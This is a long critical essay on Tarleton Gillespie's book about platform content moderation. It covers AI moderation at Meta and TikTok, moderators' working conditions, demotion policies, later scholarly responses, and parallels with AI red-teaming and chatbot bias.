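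Models still learn from old text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that their decisions rest on "a warped mirror of past language" and that AI "can only look backward." This argument is weaker than it seems, because human reviewers also learned their language in the past, and a company can explain a new slur to a model as soon as somebody notices it. But somebody still has to notice it, so that part of Gillespie's objection holds.

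Written rules are also of limited help to models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a test based on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, and reports that giving models the platform's full policy did not close the gap in their performance. Bluesky's existing system also had large gaps. Human annotators reviewed posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already acted on and found that nearly 35 percent were unsafe posts the platform had missed.

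The fairest comparison is between the models and the moderation that platforms already had. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small language model for labeling content, observes that software and front-line reviewers make the vast majority of decisions on any large platform, and that companies mostly forbid those reviewers to use discretion. A model doesn't need a good newspaper editor's judgment to match a hurried reviewer following a checklist. Gillespie anticipated this, writing that automatic tools only had to be as good as existing review for platforms to seriously consider letting them remove posts.

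AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That headline refers to staff, but the News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes a goal of automating more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. That share may not include much of the difficult work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division in which models handle easy cases quickly and people keep the hard ones, so a platform could automate 90 percent of its reviews and still leave every hard case to people.

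In November 2026 Meta told the *Guardian* that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that Meta employees told the newspaper the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Both accounts could be true, since an improvement on average may come mostly from easy cases in English, and the systems would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that people made. Gillespie claimed that algorithms were incapable of the interpretation that moderation requires, and even this improvement is enough to make that claim outdated.

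### The people who review

Policy teams are at the top of the moderation hierarchy. Gillespie estimates that a few hundred people, largely white, young and Californian, oversee the policies of the enormous global platforms. Front-line reviewers work below them, most of them for contractors. Facebook had about 4,500 reviewers in May 2017, when Zuckerberg promised 3,000 more. Users do much of the remaining work without pay. They flag posts, rate their own and, on Reddit, run whole forums. Some platforms give priority to flags from users with a good record or from organizations such as police departments.

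Front-line reviewers work very fast. One Google moderator estimated viewing 15,000 images a day, which would leave less than two seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Facebook's reviewers could confirm a report, reject it or pass it up to the policy team. Reviewers usually don't see who wrote a post or the conversation around it, so they can't know whether someone using a slur belongs to the group it insults. Companies accept this lack of context partly because they want every reviewer to reach the same decision. A member of Facebook's policy team compared the process to the restaurant chain Chipotle making the same burrito in New York as in California.

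In May 2017, the *Guardian* published Facebook's instructions to its reviewers. Facebook said publicly that it removed content threatening or promoting sexual violence, but in its training slides it told reviewers to leave up a sentence explaining how to snap a woman's neck, presumably because it threatened nobody in particular. Reviewers had to remove dehumanizing statements about migrants but not posts that called them thieves. Fourteen countries had laws against Holocaust denial, but Facebook blocked it only in the four that had pursued the matter with the company.

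The last of these is hard to defend as anything but convenience. The others are more understandable, and Gillespie accepts that any rule precise enough to apply in ten seconds will sometimes look ugly. He objects more strongly to the secrecy, since the public could learn of these rules only from a leak. Facebook published a version of its internal guidelines in April 2018.

The pay was often very low. The journalist Adrian Chen reported in 2014 that workers in the Philippines earned one to four dollars an hour moderating American platforms. Some of the work was also traumatic. Gillespie mentions two Microsoft moderators who sued the company over post-traumatic stress, and much larger cases followed. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators. In Kenya, former moderators sued Meta and its contractor Sama, and more than 140 of them were diagnosed with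 post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in 2024. Harrison Dupré notes that Sama has been called a "sweatshop" for its treatment of its poorly paid staff.

Mary Gray, a colleague of Gillespie's, has argued that attention to trauma can obscure the more ordinary problem that these workers have insecure jobs and few rights. Events in 2026 support her argument. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon use fewer outside moderators from companies such as Accenture. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted Meta's promise to focus on "strengthening our internal systems and workforce." APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* recounts that two months later Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some in the teams that deal with abuse. By November an employee was describing "skeleton teams,"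 some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

TikTok has made similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, and that the companies were moving some of the work elsewhere. This partly supports Gillespie's prediction that automation would shift human labor around without ending it, although automation does seem to be reducing the number of people employed. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that some of the moderators TikTok dismissed are fighting the decision.

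Critics of Meta object when people have to look at horrific images, and object again when software takes those people's jobs. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, says Meta can't win and blames its decision to grow so large. Heer has a point, but Meta could use software to spare people the worst images and still employ enough reviewers to judge the hard cases and hear appeals.

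### Removing a post or hiding it

Once somebody has judged a post objectionable, the platform can remove it or hide it from some users. Removal is blunt because it takes the post away from people who wanted it as well as those who complained. Suspending a user is more severe, since it cuts them off from contacts and years of photographs. Hiding seems gentler, as when YouTube requires viewers of some videos to sign in to an account that gives their age. Gillespie notes that this also suits Google, YouTube's owner, which wants people to sign in.

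Gillespie's main example is Tumblr, which allowed pornography but in 2013 began keeping blogs rated "adult" out of its search results. Existing followers could still reach them, but new readers would struggle to find them. Tumblr's phone app also returned no results for the tag "#gay." This was probably an attempt to block pornography, but it also hid political discussion and personal posts.

Filters can also restrict people they were never meant to restrict. German law required Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to keep adult images from minors. In 2007 Flickr stopped everyone in Germany from turning off its search filter, so adults there lost access too. This was easier than checking ages because Flickr already had a filter and could tell which country a user was in.

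Gillespie considers it arguably more dangerous for a platform to hide content without a trace than to hide it in a way users can notice. Users who get no results for "#gay" can see that something is wrong and complain, as Tumblr's users did, but a plausible page of results gives them no reason to suspect that anything is missing. He also fears that people will lose a common public space if each unknowingly sees a different version of the same platform. He admits that personalized feeds already show everyone something different, so this second worry is less specific to moderation.

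Removal can still be much worse for the people affected, and Gillespie calls it the harshest approach. Tumblr's later ban on adult content destroyed a forum that its earlier filters had only made harder to find. The secrecy of hiding posts is also easier to fix than the loss caused by removing them. From 2012, Twitter showed a notice in place of any tweet it withheld in one country at a government's request. The European Union's Digital Services Act also generally requires platforms to give reasons when they make a post less visible. But the explanation goes to the person who wrote the post, and readers who never saw it may still not know that it exists.

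## What reviewers and later scholars made of the book

Reviewers mostly accepted Gillespie's main claim. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2019, agreed that keeping a site from turning into a cesspool is the major platforms' "central function." Will Duffield, who reviewed it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted the line about moderation as a commodity and did not dispute it. Stein (2022), in *Tarleton Gillespie, Custodians of the Internet*, called the book foundational for internet studies. None of the three asked how Gillespie could show that anybody buys moderation. They objected mainly to what he left out and how little he proposed.

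### Services the book leaves out

Duffield offers better evidence for the commodity claim than Gillespie does, pointing out that two smaller video sites, Full30 and Vimeo, set themselves apart from YouTube with different rules on firearms and nudity. Somebody who posted gun videos on Full30 gave up YouTube's far larger audience, and the rules are the obvious reason. But these were niche sites, so they show only that some people choose a platform for its rules.

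Duffield worries more than Gillespie does about governments. Gillespie thinks platforms have similar rules because they are in similar positions and copy one another. Duffield notes that American platforms almost uniformly adopted European bans on hate speech while the European Commission was threatening regulation. He fears that governments can use private rules to suppress speech that their constitutions would not let them ban. If he is right, platforms do part of their moderation for regulators rather than customers. The timing doesn't prove this, since advertisers and many users also wanted hate speech gone.

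Tushnet, who volunteers for the Archive of Our Own, a nonprofit fan fiction site, wishes Gillespie had given some attention to noncommercial services. The archive asks authors to label their own stories and gives readers filters to avoid what they don't want. Gillespie's definition of a platform includes processing data for advertising and profit, so it excludes such sites. That is a pity, because they are the natural comparison for testing whether platforms moderate as they do because they are large or because they are businesses. The archive also gives his thesis some support. Fans founded it partly because commercial sites such as LiveJournal had deleted their stories, so its permissive rules were much of its appeal, even though it was not a business.

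Mastodon, a social network with no central owner, is harder to fit into the book. Volunteers run many of its servers. Each server has its own rules, and its moderators can cut off contact with servers they consider badly run. Gillespie's hierarchy, with a policy team at the top and contractors below, hardly exists there. The software is much the same everywhere, so people who compare servers mainly compare members and moderation. But many newcomers join the big server that the official app suggests, so even on Mastodon people often don't choose a server for its rules.

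Stein wanted more interviews with designers, moderators and users. This is a fair criticism, since policy writers are more prominent among Gillespie's interviewees than front-line reviewers. Stein also wanted more about the internet's infrastructure, and suggested that moderators might be unnecessary if the internet hadn't been built for interactivity. That may be true, but social media depends on that interactivity too.

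### What Gillespie proposes

Two reviewers thought the book offered few answers. Tushnet wrote that it highlights nuance "rather than answering questions." Duffield also found few solutions, though he preferred this lack to the legislative remedies in Gillespie's online addendum.

The last chapter does contain proposals. Gillespie dismisses the usual list, which includes more moderators, better software and outside auditors, as "just tweaks." He then makes five suggestions of his own, and admits that some are "almost certain never to happen":

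1. Platforms should show users what they already know about a post. If accounts that a woman has blocked are swarming one of her tweets, Twitter could show her how many there are and how fast they are arriving.
2. Users should share in the judging as well as the labor. They could tag videos as violent or false, and subscribe to filters built from other people's tags, which he calls "collective lenses." The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, might run one for racist material.
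3. A person's blocks and preferences should follow her from one platform to another.
4. Companies should build platforms that don't depend on popularity, perhaps by charging users a fee.
5. For a decade, platforms should hire only women, queer people and people of color, because they might notice harms that the present staff overlook.

The hiring rule would almost certainly be illegal in the United States, and Gillespie calls it outrageous. He also explains that companies won't make preferences portable because users could then leave more easily. That suggests somebody would have to force them, but he doesn't say who would do it.

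The collective lenses are the most practical of the five, and something like them now exists. Since 2024 Bluesky has let users subscribe to labeling services that other people run, and decide whether to hide the posts those services label. This answers part of the reviewers' complaint. But a filter protects only the people who subscribe to it, so it does little for somebody whose harassers are spreading lies about her to everyone else.

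Gillespie also thinks Facebook gave up too soon on letting users vote. In 2012 its users could veto a policy change if 30 percent of them, roughly 300 million people, took part. Only 0.038 percent voted. A clear majority of voters opposed the change, but Facebook went ahead with it and abolished the veto. Gillespie would have treated the vote as a clumsy first step, since hundreds of thousands of people had turned out over an obscure data policy. He has a point, because no company could expect 300 million votes on such a question, so the low turnout is poor evidence that users don't want a say.

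Gillespie's most ambitious idea is that platforms could use AI to infer from people's posts what they value as citizens, and show them where those values conflict. He treats every post as a small claim about what the platform should allow. But people post many things they wouldn't defend as a general rule, and a man who sent a hundred threats would be counted as making a hundred such claims. Gillespie says he does not know how to carry out the idea. Tushnet, who ends her review with "If only we knew how," considers it perhaps his most provocative question.

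Tushnet's sharper criticism is that Gillespie's interest in procedure is his own version of neutrality. He attacks platforms for posing as impartial referees, but he seldom says which posts they ought to remove, and he doesn't quite decide even about the napalm photograph. Tushnet seems right, though Gillespie's position is consistent, because one can believe that the public should help choose a platform's values without knowing which values it ought to choose. She also has serious doubts about procedural duties, because they might be so expensive that no competitor to Facebook could arise, and she would rather rely on antitrust law. Exempting small companies, as the European Union does for many of its rules, partly addresses that worry.

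Gillespie later defended the lack of solutions in *The Fact of Content Moderation* (2023), arguing that researchers need not solve the industry's problems, "at least not on the terms in which they offer them." This is a good reply to a company that wants free advice, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to decide what to require of the company.

### Judging systems instead of posts

Sarah Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) supplies some of the interviews that Stein found missing from Gillespie's book. Roberts spoke to paid moderators from Silicon Valley to the Philippines. She agrees that platforms depend on moderation, but she begins with the workers rather than the rules. Stein describes Roberts's book as building on Gillespie's, but Roberts had already published on "commercial content moderation," her name for this work, in 2016.

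Roberts emphasizes how thoroughly companies hide the workers who moderate content. That is awkward for Gillespie's claim that moderation is the commodity platforms offer, because companies usually boast about what they sell. Gillespie could answer that restaurants don't show customers the dishwashing either. Users want a pleasant site, and they may enjoy it more if they never think about the moderation. This answer is reasonable, but it treats moderation as an input to the commodity rather than the commodity itself.

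In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) takes moderation as seriously as Gillespie does but rejects the usual picture of it as a kind of court, in which a hierarchy of moderators applies rules to one post after another. Regulators who think this way conclude that the remedy for mistakes is an appeal. Douek wants them to look at the decisions companies make before any case arises. If a company makes its nudity detector slightly more sensitive, for example, it may change what happens to millions of photographs a day, and no single appeal would reveal this. Among other remedies, she proposes separating the employees who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying. Another Jotwell review, of a draft of her article, concludes that the subject has more to learn from administrative law than from courts.

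Cory Doctorow's post about Douek's argument, *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022), lists the kind of mistakes she means. One platform blocked volunteers who were making masks because it was enforcing a ban on mask advertisements. An appeal might restore the volunteers' posts, but it would not change the system that removed them.

Douek's criticism applies to some of Gillespie's book, since he often reasons from scandals over single decisions. But Facebook deleted the napalm photograph under a standing policy, which is the kind of earlier decision that interests Douek. Kate Klonick, whose work helped establish the account Douek attacks, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that individual decisions are part of the system too. This matters because outsiders often discover flaws in a system through one of its decisions. Facebook, for example,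 clarified its rule on real names only after it had suspended hundreds of drag queens.

A moderation system can also work much worse in some languages than in others, which is easy to miss in a book about platforms that operate mainly in English. In *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023) found "severe limitations" in machine learning's ability to keep up with hateful language, drawing on a project in which fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya helped to label it. This supports Gillespie's view that moderation requires interpretation, and suggests that much of the necessary knowledge is local. Their evidence predates Meta's newer systems, but Meta's employees have described similar trouble outside English.

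### Data and attention as the product

Other scholars describe what platforms sell differently. Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2016), published before Gillespie's book, treats platforms as businesses that extract data. In *Restricting Platform Creep* (2026), Arun described the social media and AI industry as driven by data and focused on holding users' attention by targeting their vulnerabilities. On this account, moderation looks like one of the costs of keeping people on a site where the company can observe them and show them advertisements.

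Gillespie comes close to agreeing. He writes that platforms adjust what people see to produce the "right" feed for each user, and that "right" may mean ethical and healthy, but also whatever increases engagement, advertising revenue and data collection. This is a large concession, because if a company adjusts its feed to collect data, the feed is a means of getting something else to sell.

The two accounts are compatible, because advertisers can pay for attention and data while users, most of whom pay nothing, come partly for the moderation. But then platforms mostly give moderation away to obtain the attention and data they sell.

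### How Gillespie widened the argument

In the book, Gillespie wrote that moderation decisions should not be automated, "and perhaps cannot be." His article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) relies on the first claim. Even if companies could automate moderation effectively, he argues, "it is not clear that we should." This position is safer than the claim that moderation cannot be automated, since improvements in software would not disprove it. It also needs more argument, because a company that can make fewer mistakes with software has at least one good reason to use it.

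Gillespie's bigger revision concerns posts that platforms leave up but stop promoting. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) describes how this works, drawing on company documents and informal conversations with a dozen or more employees of five platforms. Facebook announced such a policy in 2018 and YouTube in 2019, both for material that came close to breaking their rules. YouTube's examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat.

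To recommend videos, YouTube's software picks out a few hundred that might interest a viewer and then ranks them. If a classifier identifies a video as borderline, YouTube can leave it out of the selection, so that the software never recommends it, or rank it lower, so that fewer people see it. It can also do either for only some viewers. To train the classifier, YouTube pays people to rate sample videos using the same manual that Google uses to judge the quality of search results.

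Zuckerberg defended demoting posts instead of deleting them by arguing that people engage more with posts as they get closer to whatever line Facebook draws, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them, so moving the line would only move the problem. Gillespie doubts this theory, and notes that the graphs Zuckerberg published with it only looked mathematical. Employees gave Gillespie less noble reasons, including that demoting a post provokes fewer accusations of censorship than removing it. A platform can also keep earning money from people who seek out a demoted post.

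These policies support the commodity claim more than anything in the book's account of removal does. By 2016 recommendations accounted for 70 percent of the time people spent watching YouTube, so deciding what not to recommend affects the main thing viewers get. YouTube later reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time, on average, watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly check this figure, because YouTube decides which videos are borderline.

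Gillespie concludes that demotion is a form of moderation, and he is right about borderline posts, which the company judges objectionable and tries to keep people from seeing. But he extends the word to Facebook's decisions to show less news or less politics in general, and says "that's all moderation." It would be better to ask why the company demoted something, because making room for family photographs is different from suppressing a false cure. Gillespie's best reply is that companies mix the two motives, as YouTube did when it used a manual about quality to find harmful videos. That makes some cases hard to classify, but it doesn't make every ranking decision a judgment about what is acceptable.

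He also identifies a problem that disclosure may not solve. A company can tell users that it has demoted their post, but nobody can say how many people would otherwise have seen it. Each person who sees a post may pass it on, so there is no normal audience size to compare against.

### From platforms to AI models

Gillespie has more recently considered whether AI companies are repeating the history of moderation. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay with no new data, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare moderation with red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. They note that AI companies worry about much the same things as platforms, such as hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. Like platforms, the companies turned early to their own employees, who may overlook harms to people unlike themselves, and then passed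 some of the work to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, used several hundred untrained crowdworkers to try to get harmful responses from an early chatbot. The companies also decide largely in private what counts as harmful.

The commodity claim may fit AI models better than it fits platforms. Gillespie and colleagues write that the first company to "tame" its models could capture the market, because business customers want chatbots that behave consistently. These customers pay, so they are much more clearly buying something. But some of what they want is accuracy rather than moderation. Air Canada, for example, was liable in 2024 because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information.

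While moderators mostly judge what other people have posted, red-teamers may also have to think like a racist or a sex trafficker and invent the requests such a person would make. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury," the distress of acting against one's own principles. They add that organizers may be wrong to call an event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people who need help don't always ask for it.

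User reports also work differently for chatbots than for platforms. ChatGPT's "thumbs down" menu let users complain that the model had refused when it shouldn't have, an option that platforms' flags don't offer. But usually only the person who asked for a chatbot's answer sees it, and someone who wanted help with a crime and got it has no reason to report the answer.

The same privacy makes bias harder to notice. For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) ran five prompts fifty times each on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two versions of Microsoft's Bing in the spring of 2023. He discloses that he works for Microsoft. One prompt was for a love story and didn't specify the couple's sexes. Only one of the 198 stories was definitely about a gay couple, while three ended with a character's death. Another prompt was for a story about a quarrel at a family gathering on a significant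 holiday. Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 were set at Thanksgiving.

Companies have since replaced those models, and current ones may do better, but Gillespie's main worry doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Researchers can count which groups appear on television, and even on a large platform they can study whose posts get attention. But a person who asks a chatbot for a love story sees only one, and can't tell that the others are nearly all alike. Gillespie considers having the chatbot ask about the characters before it writes, but recognizes that users might find this tiresome and switch to a competitor.

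A more basic difference is that Gillespie defines platforms partly by the fact that they did not produce most of what they circulate, whereas an AI company's own software produces the answers. The company therefore can't plausibly call itself a conduit. Some of the remedies still apply to AI. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads* recommends that AI tools have clearer rules, explain their decisions, use warnings instead of blocks where possible and involve users in appeals. Critics of social media have asked for nearly all of this.

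Arun argues that scholars should study social media and AI together. Only a few firms have the data and computing power to build the most widely used models, and some of them also run platforms. AI also writes some of the posts on platforms and replaces some of the people who review them. Arun uses the term "platform creep" to describe how such firms gain influence over communication, over institutions such as the press and universities, and over the laws that are supposed to restrain them. She thinks regulation tends to fail if it ignores any of these three kinds of influence. Antitrust law, for instance, can reduce one firm's power but cannot address harmful practices across the industry.

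This goes well beyond Gillespie's question of how platforms should moderate. If Arun is right, even a well-moderated Facebook could have too much power. Her case for joining the two fields is strong for a company like Meta, which runs platforms, builds models and uses AI to review posts. But scholars who join the fields will still need to distinguish removing a post from writing an answer. People can usually find out that Meta has removed their post and object, but they may not know to object when a chatbot leaves something out of an answer.
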